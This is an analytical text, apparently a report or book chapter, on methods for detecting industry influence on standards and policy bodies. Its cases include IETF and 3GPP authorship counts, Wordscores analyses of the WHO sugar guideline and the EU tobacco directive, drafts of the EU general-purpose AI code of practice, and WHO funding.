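In the June 2010 manuscript of his article, Simcoe estimated that each percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the development of a typical standard. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, so he concluded that commercialisation had added about 234 days, or eight months.

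The design assumes that nonstandards are free of conflict, but authors who meet fierce opposition can switch to the informational track. One protocol went through 48 revisions as a proposed standard before the IETF published it as an informational document. Such cases would remove some of the most contested drafts from the standards group. To address this, Simcoe used the number of formal requirement words, such as "MUST" and "SHALL", in the first version of each draft, which indicates the track its authors had in mind before any opposition appeared. He also compared documents within the same working group to remove lasting differences between groups.

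Even if the estimate is right, delay is not in itself evidence of capture. In Simcoe's model, members of roughly equal strength hold out for their own technology, and some of the delay is useful because the proposals improve. He notes that a committee with one much stronger member would presumably settle quickly in that member's favour. A captured working group could therefore be fast and appear harmonious by this measure. The slowdown suggests that companies were competing, which counts against a single firm having controlled the IETF in the 1990s.

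Simcoe also found that standards from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer, which may be closer to the critics' concern. He suggests that these authors are less able or less willing to make concessions. They may also have less time to revise their drafts, or meet more resistance from companies, and the delay alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

His result does not extend easily to later years. McQuistin and colleagues found that the median time from first draft to RFC rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. At 7.8 days a point, commercial participation would have had to rise by 90 points to explain the increase, and industry's share of authors probably fell, because the share from universities rose. The two studies measure time and participation differently, but something other than commercialisation must have caused most of the later slowdown.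 McQuistin and colleagues point to heavier discussion, as recent RFC authors exchange emails with many more people.

### What author lists leave out

An affiliation in the IETF database records where someone worked when they made a particular contribution. In 2020, the median RFC took more than three years, during which an author could easily change jobs, so the employer on the published document may not be the one that paid for most of the work. Doty (2021), in *Analyzing IETF Data*, argues for studying changes of employer because employers influence which standards receive staff and money. An analyst could follow people who change employer and check whether the positions they argue for change too. If their positions stay the same, the employer probably matters less than the author counts imply.

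Consultants are harder to trace. McQuistin and colleagues found that they were a stable 2 per cent of authors, but counted only people whose affiliation contained the word "Consultant". A consultant who trades under a company name would count as industry, and the client would not be identified in either case.

Some of the work has also moved from email to GitHub, a website for managing code and documents. The group that developed QUIC, a protocol for faster connections, replaced most of its email discussion with GitHub comments. In 2021, 17 of the 122 active working groups listed a GitHub repository. Perkins and colleagues report that use has kept growing and that the IETF has no complete list of these repositories. A company may therefore send fewer emails only because its engineers now hold their discussions elsewhere.

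Andrade, Braga and colleagues (2018) found in *In-Person and Remote Participation Review at IETF* that people who attended meetings in person produced about twice as many documents per head as remote participants. Attending may help people get drafts written, but authors also have more reason to attend. Either way, the author lists favour organisations that can pay for travel.

### How companies can inflate a count

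The best-known dispute over counting contributions concerns 3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications for mobile networks. Companies draft these specifications by submitting documents, called contributions, to 3GPP's working groups. While 3GPP was developing 5G, consultancies and patent analysts ranked companies by number of contributions, and Huawei usually came at or near the top. Qualcomm, an American chip designer that earns large sums from mobile patents, objected that such counts give a minor correction the same weight as a new technique, and that a company can raise its total by splitting its ideas among more documents. Qualcomm ranked lower and so had an interest in the argument, but both objections follow from simple arithmetic.

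In the invented example below, two companies each have ten ideas, and a working group accepts six from each. Company A writes one document for each idea. Company B splits each idea into three documents and also adds its name to 12 of other firms' documents, which the group would have approved anyway.

| Measure | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas accepted | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Documents submitted, including co-signed ones | 10 | 42 |
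| Documents approved, including co-signed ones | 6 | 30 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 71% |

Counting only approved documents, a common remedy, leaves B with five times A's score. The approval rate also favours B, because co-signing popular documents raises its rate. Dividing the credit for each document among its signatories would reduce the benefit of co-signing, but not the benefit of splitting.

Companies can inflate IETF and W3C counts in different ways. McQuistin and colleagues count people, not documents, so a company can't raise its count by splitting a draft, but it can by adding a junior colleague's name. A count of drafts is easier to inflate because anyone can post one. At the W3C, a company can raise its number of representatives by enrolling staff who never speak.

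People have more incentive to inflate a count that companies cite as proof of technical leadership than one that only academics use. When a count has commercial consequences, an analyst would do better to compare successive versions of a document and credit only the text that survives into the published standard. The IETF's database keeps the revisions needed for this. Matching each passage to the person who proposed it would still require reading, because the named authors also add changes that other people request.

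## The WHO sugar guideline: measuring whether a text moved towards industry

Text scaling places documents on a line between two opposed positions by comparing how often they use particular words. It is quicker than comparing drafts by reading them, and two readers may disagree about what counts as a concession. If a body's final text lies closer to the companies' submissions than its draft did, the analyst concludes that the text moved towards industry.

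Stuckler, Reeves and colleagues (2016), in *Textual analysis of sugar industry influence*, applied this method to WHO's 2015 guideline on sugars. They found almost no movement between the draft and the final version, and concluded that the process was relatively resistant to industry influence at the consultation stage. Their scale barely separates industry submissions from public-health ones, so the lack of movement is weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may well be right.

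The sugar industry's response to earlier WHO advice gave researchers good reason to check the guideline for industry influence. In 2003, WHO and FAO called for people to get less than 10 per cent of their energy from sugar. The Sugar Association, an American trade group, promised to "exercise every avenue available" to discredit the report and said it would challenge US funding for WHO. WHO consulted on a draft of the new guideline in March 2014 and published the final version in March 2015. It kept the 10 per cent limit and added a conditional recommendation of less than 5 per cent.

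### How Wordscores works

Stuckler and colleagues used Wordscores, a method that Laver, Benoit and Garry (2003), in *Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data*, devised to compare party manifestos without anyone having to read them. The analyst chooses reference texts whose positions are known or safe to assume, and gives each one a number. The program then works out how strongly each word points to each reference text:

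P(w, r) = F(w, r) ÷ Σᵣ F(w, r)

F(w, r) is word w's share of all the words in reference text r. P(w, r) is the probability that someone who comes across w is reading r. In Laver and colleagues' example, "choice" appears 10 times per 10,000 words in one reference text and 30 times in another, so P is 0.25 for the first text and 0.75 for the second.

Each word then gets a score, which is the average of the reference positions A(r) weighted by these probabilities:

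S(w) = Σᵣ P(w, r) × A(r)

If the two texts have positions −1 and +1, "choice" scores 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 1 = 0.5. Finally, the score of a new document v is the average score of its words, weighted by how often it uses them:

S(v) = Σ_w F(w, v) × S(w)

In the invented example below, an industry submission has position 0 and a health submission has position 1, and the texts contain only the words "cost" and "disease".

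| Text | "cost" | "disease" | Raw score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry reference | 75% | 25% | 0.375 | 0 |
| Health reference | 25% | 75% | 0.625 | 1 |
| Draft guideline | 40% | 60% | 0.550 | 0.7 |
| Final guideline | 50% | 50% | 0.500 | 0.5 |

"Cost" scores 0.25 and "disease" 0.75, so the draft's raw score is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.55. The raw scores of the two reference texts are much closer together than the positions the analyst gave them, because both texts use both words. Real documents share far more vocabulary. *Scaling Text with the Class Affinity Model* (Perry and Benoit, 2017) compared speeches by government and opposition leaders in an Irish confidence debate and found no statistically significant difference in the use of over 95 per cent of the words.

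Analysts therefore stretch the raw scores. Laver and colleagues did so by giving the new texts the same spread as the reference texts. According to Benoit and Laver, in *Compared to what?*, Lanny Martin and Georg Vanberg had two objections. The results depended on which new texts the analyst happened to include, and the reference texts did not return to their own positions when the program scored them. Martin and Vanberg's alternative, as Bruinsma and Gemenis (2017), in *Validating Wordscores*, write it, uses two reference texts as anchors:

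S*(v) = (S(v) − S(R1)) × (A(R2) − A(R1)) ÷ (S(R2) − S(R1)) + A(R1)

The draft in the example scores (0.55 − 0.375) × 1 ÷ 0.25 + 0 = 0.7. The final version scores 0.5, so it has moved towards industry. Martin and Vanberg stress in *Reply to Benoit and Laver* that their formula only rescales the raw scores linearly and adds no information.

Shared words can still create a false shift. Suppose all four texts also devote half their words to "sugar". That word scores 0.5, so the raw scores move closer together, but the rescaled scores stay the same. If the draft alone raises that share to three quarters, its rescaled score falls from 0.7 to 0.6, although its position on cost and disease has not changed.

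### What the sugar study found

Stuckler and colleagues collected submissions that organisations had published themselves. They reported analysing 17, seven from groups linked to the sugar industry and ten from public-health organisations. Their table lists only nine of the ten. The tenth is apparently WHO itself, since they later count it among the public-health texts.

The reference texts for the health end of the scale came from the European Public Health Alliance and the Dutch group Wemos, and those for the industry end came from the World Sugar Research Organisation and Nestlé. After rescaling, Nestlé's text had the lowest score, 0, and the Alliance's had the highest, 1.

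The draft guideline scored 0.25 and the final version 0.24. The raw score was 0.38 both times, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Stuckler and colleagues linked the small shift to the word "low", which rose from nine uses to 22, mostly in descriptions of the evidence. "Moderate" rose from four to 15. The guideline grew by 14 per cent, so "low" roughly doubled as a share of the text. The largest change was from "consumption" to "intake", which favoured neither side.

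### Testing the scale on submissions left out of it

A scale that measures closeness to industry should place industry submissions near one end and public-health submissions near the other, including submissions the analyst did not use to build the scale. Twelve submissions in the study's table allow this test.

| Texts | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Two health reference texts | 0.88, 1.00 | 0.94 |
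| Two industry reference texts | 0.00, 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Seven other public-health submissions | 0.10, 0.15, 0.16, 0.21, 0.23, 0.23, 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Five other industry submissions | 0.17, 0.18, 0.19, 0.23, 0.25 | 0.20 |

The left-out health submissions and the left-out industry submissions have the same average score. Across all 35 pairings of one from each group, the health submission scores higher in only 16, slightly fewer than chance would produce. The International Baby Food Action Network, which opposed formula makers at Codex, scores 0.15, lower than all five left-out industry groups. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, an American consumer group, scores 0.10, just below the World Sugar Research Organisation, whose text helped define the industry end of the scale.

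If WHO had replaced its draft with an average industry submission, its score would have fallen from 0.25 to about 0.20. An average public-health submission would have lowered it by the same amount. If WHO had adopted the text of Food Industry Asia, a trade group, the score would have stayed at 0.25. A change from 0.25 to 0.24 is therefore compatible with almost any amount of industry influence.

The method explains much of this failure. A word that occurs in only one reference text gets that text's position as its score, so every word found only in the Alliance's submission scores 1. The reference texts end up far apart partly because the program scores them on their own wording, which other organisations on the same side may not share.

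Nestlé was also a poor choice for the industry end of the scale, because it told WHO that it supported the 10 per cent limit, while most of the industry groups opposed the guideline. The single word "physical" separates industry from public-health submissions better than the whole scale does. Four of the seven industry submissions mentioned "physical" activity, which shifts attention from diet to exercise, compared with only one public-health submission.

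The confidence intervals do not reflect these problems. Wordscores calculates them from a document's length and the spread of its word scores, so they are narrow for a long text even if the scale measures the wrong thing.

Stuckler and colleagues removed more of the evidence when they deleted numbers, symbols and common function words before counting. If WHO had raised its main limit from 10 to 15 per cent of energy, the new figure would not have affected the score. Standard lists of function words usually include "not", so a reversed recommendation could be equally hard to detect.

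#### Wider doubts about the method

The sugar study and an earlier one on tobacco both cite *Estimating policy positions using political texts* (Klemmensen, Hobolt and Hansen, 2007) as having validated Wordscores. That evaluation used Danish manifestos and government speeches, which differ a great deal from comments on a health guideline. Bruinsma and Gemenis reread it and argued that, even on those texts, Wordscores agreed with expert judgements less well than an older hand-coding method did.

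Bruinsma and Gemenis tested Wordscores on 164 parties in 23 countries. Its estimates always agreed less with expert surveys and hand-coded positions than those sources agreed with each other. The researchers checked British manifestos by hand and found that most of the words Wordscores used to measure attitudes to European integration appeared in sentences about something else. Wordscores placed UKIP, which campaigned for Britain to leave the EU, in the middle of the scale. The documents varied in quality, which may have hurt the results, and Bruinsma and Gemenis think selecting and trimming them more carefully would help.

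They also found that two versions of the Wordscores program for Stata, a statistics package, gave quite different results, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.62. One version divides a word's count by all the words in the new text, and the other divides only by the words that also occur in the reference texts. In the first version, words missing from the reference texts add nothing to the total but still count in the denominator, which pulls the score towards 0, the industry end of the scale in the sugar study. This could explain why all 12 left-out submissions, including those from health campaigners, had raw scores below 0.5, the midpoint between the two positions. Stuckler and colleagues name the release of Stata they used but not the version of Wordscores, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

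### The robustness check and its limits

Because the choice of reference texts can affect the results, Stuckler and colleagues repeated the analysis with all 17 texts as references, and report that the main results did not change. This check cannot replace a test on submissions left out of the reference set, because it leaves none out. The one change they mention is that the Center for Science in the Public Interest moved closer to the public-health position once its submission became a reference text. The method would produce this shift for almost any document, since using a document as a health reference assigns its distinctive words to the health side.

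The ten public-health reference texts also included one from WHO, but the article does not specify which. If it was the draft or the final guideline, WHO's own words helped define the public-health end of the scale that the program used to measure WHO's distance from industry.

The researchers also acknowledge that proving an absence of influence is harder than proving its presence. Companies may copy WHO's vocabulary, and UN agencies may pick up industry's, so similar wording need not mean a similar position. Nor could the researchers examine influence on the draft. Before it was published, WHO had consulted on the guideline's scope and research questions, and an expert group had assessed the evidence. WHO did not invite company representatives to join that group. As with WHO's alcohol consultations, a comparison that starts from the published draft misses these earlier choices.

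### Where "low quality" came from

The increase in "low" looks like a concession because industry submissions had attacked the strength of the evidence. The International Food & Beverage Alliance, for example, argued that there was too little scientific support for a 5 per cent limit. The draft summary based this limit on ecological studies, which compare whole populations. The final summary based it on "very low quality evidence" from such studies.

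WHO's own procedures are another possible explanation. Its guideline groups use a system called GRADE to rate evidence from high to very low. Sugar Nutrition UK, an industry body, had already quoted the words "very low quality" in its comments on the draft, which suggests that the draft gave the grade somewhere and that the final version repeated it in the summary. Not all the new labels suited industry. In the final text, WHO rated the evidence for the 10 per cent limit "moderate", although the World Sugar Research Organisation had called it an inadequate basis for a guideline.

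Both explanations could be true, since WHO may have displayed its grades more prominently because industry had complained. The added words may also have had practical effects, because a government that does not want to act can quote "very low quality" back to WHO. But a word count cannot show whether WHO added the words because of lobbying or to follow a handbook.

Checking whether WHO met specific requests is more informative than comparing scores. This method, called preference attainment, measures influence by how close the final decision is to what each actor asked for. WHO kept both limits on sugar intake. It also kept its statement that reducing sugars to below 5 per cent of energy does no harm, which the World Sugar Research Organisation had disputed. It added the word "free" before "sugars" in its recommendations, although Sugar Nutrition UK had called the distinction between free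 and other sugars unscientific. These outcomes support Stuckler and colleagues' conclusion much better than the scores do, though they come from the few examples the article quotes rather than a full list of requests.

### The tobacco directive

Two years earlier, *Quantifying the influence of the tobacco industry on EU governance* (Costa, Gilmore and colleagues, 2014) had used Wordscores on the EU's Tobacco Products Directive and found a clear shift towards industry. David Stuckler and Martin McKee worked on both studies. The tobacco team collected 20 documents from 18 organisations. They gave eight tobacco industry texts the position 0 and five health texts the position 1, then scored the other seven documents and three successive EU texts.

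| Text | Score (95% interval) | "econom-" | "health" | "commiss-" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU consultation document, 2010 | 0.52 (0.50–0.54) | 0% | 1.50% | 0.15% |
| European Commission proposal, 2012 | 0.45 (0.43–0.46) | 0.20% | 1.29% | 1.24% |
| Final directive, 2014 | 0.40 (0.39–0.42) | 0.25% | 1.21% | 1.01% |
| Average tobacco industry text | – | 0.14% | 0.87% | 0.96% |
| Average health group text | – | 0.05% | 1.71% | 0.25% |

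The last three columns show how often words with these roots appear. Costa and colleagues read the rise in economic language and the fall in health language as movement towards the industry's arguments. But "econom-" words appeared almost twice as often in the final directive as in the tobacco companies' texts, so not all of the increase can come from copying them.

Part of the first shift probably reflects a change in the type of document. The 2010 text was a consultation paper, while the other two were a legislative proposal and a law, which have to mention the Commission often. The tobacco companies happened to mention it about four times as often as the health groups did. Applying the Wordscores formula to the published frequencies gives "commiss-" a score of about 0.14, so using the word moves a text's score towards industry. The sharp increase in its use accounts for roughly a tenth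 of the shift between the first two texts. Laver and colleagues advise analysts to choose reference texts that use the same vocabulary in the same context as the new ones, a condition that the consultation paper and the law meet to different degrees.

The second shift, from 0.45 to 0.40, is better evidence because it is between a proposed law and the law that followed. The intervals do not overlap, and mentions of the Commission became slightly less frequent.

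The strongest support for Costa and colleagues comes from evidence other than the word counts. The Commission dropped plain packaging and limits on shop displays before it published its proposal. The European Parliament and member states then cut the size of picture warnings from 75 to 65 per cent of the pack and rejected a ban on slim cigarettes, and Parliament delayed a ban on menthol by five years. All these changes suited the industry. The change from 75 to 65 alone would not have moved the score, because Costa and colleagues had also removed numbers. They add that the first text may have been so close to the public-health position that it could move only towards industry.

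Costa and colleagues also came closer to a test on left-out texts in one check, which used only four documents as references, two from Philip Morris International and two from the European Public Health Alliance, and scored the rest from those. They report that the main results held, but the article's main text does not give the scores of the other nine tobacco and health documents. The seven documents from other organisations cannot make up for these missing scores, since they scored between 0.33 and 0.40 and none came from a health group.

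Peeters, Costa and colleagues (2015) studied the lobbying itself in *The revision of the 2014 European tobacco products directive*, using 581 documents obtained through freedom of information requests and 28 leaked from Philip Morris International. Such records can show who asked for a change and when, which a comparison of vocabulary cannot.

The difference between the scores in the two Wordscores studies is only weak evidence that WHO resists industry better than the EU does, because the sugar scale could hardly have registered a shift of the kind found in the tobacco directive. Stuckler and colleagues do offer plausible reasons why WHO might be more resistant, such as its exclusive concern with health and its use of independent evidence reviews.

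### What language models add

*How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) describes the methods that followed Wordscores. Wordfish, introduced in 2008, places documents on a single scale without reference texts. Researchers later trained classifiers on labelled examples, and many now ask a large language model to score the text directly.

In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) asked language models where each sentence stood between two named positions, such as left and right, and averaged the answers. The best models' results correlated above 0.90 with positions based on expert coding, crowd workers or votes in the US Senate. The method also worked on European Parliament speeches in ten languages.

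This would remove several of the problems in the sugar study. A model can interpret "not" and distinguish 10 per cent from 15. It can also label a sentence irrelevant to the question, so routine wording need not pull every document towards the middle. The analyst does not have to choose reference texts, but the wording of the question can influence the results in a similar way and needs the same scrutiny.

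Averaging sentence scores can still hide an important change. If a guideline has 300 sentences and the one containing the main limit moves 50 points towards industry on a 100-point scale, the document's average changes by less than 0.2 points. Tracking named items across drafts avoids this. A model also can't determine from the text alone whether "very low quality" came from a lobbyist or from GRADE.

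Respondents write consultation submissions for an audience, which affects any method that relies on them. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, examined 348 responses to the European Commission's consultation on AI regulation from organisations that had both answered survey questions and submitted a text. They had a language model score each text five times for concern about safety, rights and the explainability of AI systems. The five sets of scores were almost identical, but their correlations with the organisations' survey answers were only 0.03 to 0.18.

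Business associations expressed about one point more concern in their texts than in the survey, on a scale from 0 to 5. Public authorities and several non-business groups showed smaller or opposite gaps. A scale built on the texts could therefore place business closer to its critics than its survey answers would. The survey is not a perfect benchmark, since the model scored how prominent a concern was in a text, while respondents rated how strong it was. Even so, the near-perfect repeatability of the scores did not mean that they measured what the organisations reported thinking.

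Le Mens and Gallego also urge researchers to validate their results. For a guideline, an analyst can score submissions from both sides that were not used to design the scale or the question. The analyst can also insert changes that industry requested into a copy of the draft and see how far the score moves. If raising the sugar limit to 15 per cent barely changes the score, an unchanged score for the real guideline is not evidence of resistance to industry.

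## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI: what successive drafts added and dropped

Analysts can track named items through a text only if the body publishes its drafts. The drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI published three drafts before the final version, so anyone can check which obligations they added, changed or dropped at each stage. Finding out who asked for the changes is much harder.

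The AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which can be built into many products. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that are specific to the capabilities of such models. The code is a voluntary guide to showing compliance with these duties, though following it is not conclusive proof. Providers may also be able to use it until these models have harmonised standards like those JTC 21 is writing for high-risk systems.

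The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the code. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, report nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and academia. The chairs and vice-chairs, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, published the first draft on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues published the final safety chapter, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the AI Act's deadline. The Commission and a board of member states approved the code in August, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*.

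### Following an item from draft to draft

In item tracking, the analyst makes a table with a row for each risk or obligation and a column for each draft, and records whether the item is required, optional or absent. The analyst also records who asked for each change, and keeps the exact words behind every entry so that a second coder can check it. This method can detect changes that word-based comparison, as used on the WHO sugar guideline, would barely detect. For example, the word "discrimination" appears in all four versions of the code, although its legal weight changed.

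The coding scheme needs a fourth status, "conditional", for risks that providers must consider but must fully assess only if they conclude that certain criteria are met. The table below covers the four risks specified in the final text and four others.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Required | Required | Required | Required |
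| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Harmful manipulation | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Automated AI research | Required, as a separate risk | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Required | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
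| Privacy | Optional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Absent, but raised as an open question | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |

The number of required risks fell from six to five to four because the chairs merged automated AI research into loss of control, which the second draft called "loss of human oversight", and removed discrimination from the required list.

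In the second draft, the chairs described large-scale illegal discrimination as a risk from models' tendencies, for example when organisations use models to make high-stakes decisions about many people. In the third, they moved it to a list of other risks "for potential consideration". A provider had to select such a risk only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose it and the risk was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the final text, providers must draw on examples that include non-discrimination when they compile their first list of possible risks, and then decide which are systemic. This is firmer than the third draft but weaker than the second.

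In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology, campaign groups objected that the third draft downgraded fundamental rights, child abuse material and intimate images to voluntary measures in an appendix. The table supports their objection on discrimination, but the chairs had never put child abuse material or intimate images on the required list. The wording on those two did soften in March, from a commitment to consider them to considering them "as appropriate".

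A risk can also keep the same status while its scope changes. Manipulation was a required risk throughout. In the first draft it included large-scale misinformation and loss of trust in the media. In the third it covered only distortions of people's behaviour that lead them into harmful decisions, and in the final text the chairs added distortions of their beliefs. Analysts can record such changes by splitting a broad risk into several rows, but they then have to make more judgements about where one item ends and another begins.

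Each entry combines separate parts of a draft. In the first draft, signatories "will treat" all six risks as systemic, but another clause let them determine which were "particularly relevant" to their model. Coding all six as required therefore slightly overstates that draft's requirements, and may exaggerate how much later drafts weakened the treatment of discrimination.

### Obligations that became lighter or heavier

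The chairs explained many of their changes in notes to the third draft. The table gives five examples, which are not a representative sample.

| Obligation | Second draft | Third draft | Chairs' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-evaluating a model | Every six months | When specified triggers occur | Avoids unnecessary work |
| Monitoring a model after its retirement | Required | Dropped | Hard to do, especially for models that anyone can download |
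| Publishing safety frameworks and model reports | Required, with redactions | Only where necessary to assess and reduce risk | Fits the AI Act better |
| Keeping records of serious incidents | 12 months | 36 months | Stakeholders thought 12 months too short |
| Writing scenarios of how each risk could arise | No separate measure | At least one per selected risk | Links identifying risks to analysing them |

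Three of these changes reduced the burden on providers and two increased it. This count would be a poor measure of industry influence because it gives a longer record-keeping period the same weight as a narrower duty to publish. An analyst could ask independent experts to rate the importance of each change without telling them who wanted it.

The chairs' notes rarely identify who asked for a change, usually attributing requests to "stakeholders". In one case, some stakeholders worried about outside evaluators who would not protect trade secrets, and the chairs clarified that providers may refuse such evaluators even if that leaves no qualified ones. The content suggests that the request came from companies that own the secrets, since they had the most obvious reason to make it, but this is an inference.

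In the last published draft, in March, the chairs created a category of "safely derived models", which could reuse the risk analysis of the model they came from. They warned that too broad a definition of similar models would "potentially open a big loop-hole", and asked for critical feedback. The nearest equivalent in the final text, "similarly safe or safer models", is wider because it no longer requires one model to derive from the other. A model that was on the market before the code appeared can also serve as the safe reference without having gone through the code's risk assessment, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The final text still requires comparisons of benchmark scores and known characteristics.

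### Who had access to the chairs

All participants could join working groups and comment on the drafts in writing. They had two weeks for the first draft, just under four weeks over Christmas and New Year for the second, and 19 days for the third. The AI Office received 427 submissions to its opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Each organisation could send only one response to the survey on the first draft, so dividing these numbers by the nearly 1,000 participants would not give a response rate.

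Model providers had an additional way to give input. The Commission's announcement, reproduced in theinternetofthings.eu's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, said the first draft drew on the consultation and on a workshop for these companies. The chairs continued to hold provider workshops in later rounds. When the third draft came out, the Commission also planned workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models, but by then discrimination had already been removed from the list of risks that providers had to assess.

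In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, published a joint investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*. It drew on interviews and lobbying papers, including a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The groups concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the code (Euronews 2025). Two months later, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. If so, those companies could comment on wording that other participants had not seen, and comparing the published drafts would not reveal the exchange.

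The two campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudsman that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025). Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the groups said the Commission had not answered this criticism. The European Writers' Council, whose members have a stake in the code's copyright rules, also called the process flawed and favourable to the AI industry.

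The newspaper Dawn reported that EU officials rejected the claim that industry pressure had watered down the code. The chairs had stressed in their drafts that the AI Office chose them partly for their independence, including their lack of financial interests, and that they wanted the process to be as transparent as possible. The consumer organisation BEUC, which had contributed since September 2024, welcomed the "openness" of the process in *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025).

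There were also practical reasons for separate workshops. Only a few companies provide the most advanced models, and they know which tests are feasible. The code is voluntary, so the Commission needed them to sign it. These reasons justify meeting the companies, but not keeping the agendas and attendance lists from other participants. An analyst could use those records to compare the hours each group spent with the chairs. The campaigners' evidence shows that access was unequal, but not by how much.

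### Why the timing does not show the cause

Discrimination lost its required status between 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. Meta wrote its paper in early 2025, which makes company pressure a plausible cause. But in the same 12 weeks the chairs received 336 submissions, took legal advice from the AI Office, and met member states and members of the European Parliament, and any of these could also have prompted the change.

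The chairs said they had narrowed the list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and that other parts of the AI Act and other laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms, dealt better with some of the risks they removed. This fits the text of the Act, since a much weaker model can also discriminate against large numbers of people. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputed this interpretation, arguing that the Act acknowledges international approaches that treat discrimination as a risk, and that advanced models would amplify existing harms through their scale.

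The legal reason does not fully explain the timing either. The Act's definition had not changed since the first draft, and the chairs had already listed it among their criteria in the second draft, which still included discrimination. Lobbying or legal advice may have changed their view between December and March. They may also just have had time to look again, since they had warned in December that they might not yet have addressed the passages they left unchanged.

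After campaigners protested in March, the chairs strengthened the final text's wording on non-discrimination and added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of risk. Inferring cause from timing would therefore attribute these changes to campaigners, just as it would attribute the March change to companies.

Governments were pushing as well. Euronews reported at the end of April that the US Mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. The campaigners' letter cited concern among EU legislators about the weakening of fundamental rights. Companies did not all want the same thing. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, objected to the four risks that remained and wanted companies to be able to focus on more immediate concerns. To allege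 capture here, an analyst would first have to establish which companies shared an interest.

### What the published record would allow

No published study appears to have quantified the changes between the drafts or matched them to stakeholders' requests. Two coders could independently track every commitment across the four texts, report how often they agreed, and count the obligations that became lighter or heavier at each stage. This would show the direction of change but not who caused it.

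To include participants' requests, an analyst could start with the responses they chose to publish, such as those from BEUC, CDT and Hugging Face. These are not a representative sample, because organisations are more likely to publish positions they are proud of, and Meta's paper was confidential. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights*, a 2026 analysis with Corporate Europe Observatory, is a partial model. It compared the Commission's proposals for another package of digital laws with the positions of large technology companies and their associations, but an analysis of the code would also need everyone else's positions. For example, providers might have requested 40 specific changes, 20 of which appeared in the next draft. If civil society groups or governments had also requested 12 of those 20, only the other eight could suggest distinctive provider influence,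 and the chairs might have made some of those anyway.

The AI Office has much better data from its survey on the first draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Respondents could rate each measure on a four-point scale, from removing it entirely to leaving it nearly unchanged. They also placed themselves in one of 11 categories, including model providers, civil society and rightsholders. The AI Office promised to keep the responses confidential, but it could publish the ratings by category without naming anyone if it merged categories with very few respondents.

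Even these ratings would not settle the case of discrimination, because respondents rated the list of six risks as a whole. A company that wanted a shorter list and a campaign group that wanted a longer one could both have asked for substantial edits. The survey also asked which risks the chairs should add, but not which to remove. Any requests to drop discrimination would be in the written comments, which the AI Office would have to summarise by category before outsiders could compare them with the third draft.

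## Funding at WHO, ICANN and the IGF

Many governance bodies publish who pays for their work, whereas outsiders cannot tell how many hours each group spent with the chairs of the EU code. WHO's accounts show how much each donor gives and how much comes with conditions. ICANN's accounts are as detailed, but its payers attach almost no conditions. The IGF relies on a small UN trust fund and on each year's host country.

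### How money can steer an agenda

An earmarked contribution is money given to an organisation for a purpose the donor specifies. Sridhar (2012), in *Who Sets the Global Health Research Agenda?*, suggests that donors earmark to push their own goals, tie payment to results and monitor the work more closely. At WHO, they negotiate these contributions outside the organisation's formal decision-making. A department with money for one disease and none for another will do more about the first, so donors can influence its priorities without giving orders.

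Project money can also keep a topic on the agenda by paying staff, who then have a reason to want the project to continue. WHO came to depend in this way on the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, whose funding will shrink once polio is eradicated. In 2017, WHO's member states noted this reliance "with great concern".

A donor can also threaten to stop paying, or a lobby can threaten to turn a donor against the organisation, as the Sugar Association did with WHO. Financial accounts are least useful for detecting such threats, because a successful threat does not show up in them.

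| Route | Record that can reveal it | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Earmarking | Contributions by donor and purpose | What the donor asked for before signing |
| Staff on project money | Staff costs by source of funds | Whether staff favour their own topic |
| Threat of withdrawal | Late, suspended or cancelled payments | Threats that worked, after which the donor kept paying |

### Who pays for WHO

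WHO has two main sources of income. Member states pay compulsory dues, called assessed contributions, which depend mainly on national income. WHO can spend these as it likes. Governments, foundations, companies and other UN agencies also make voluntary contributions, most of them earmarked.

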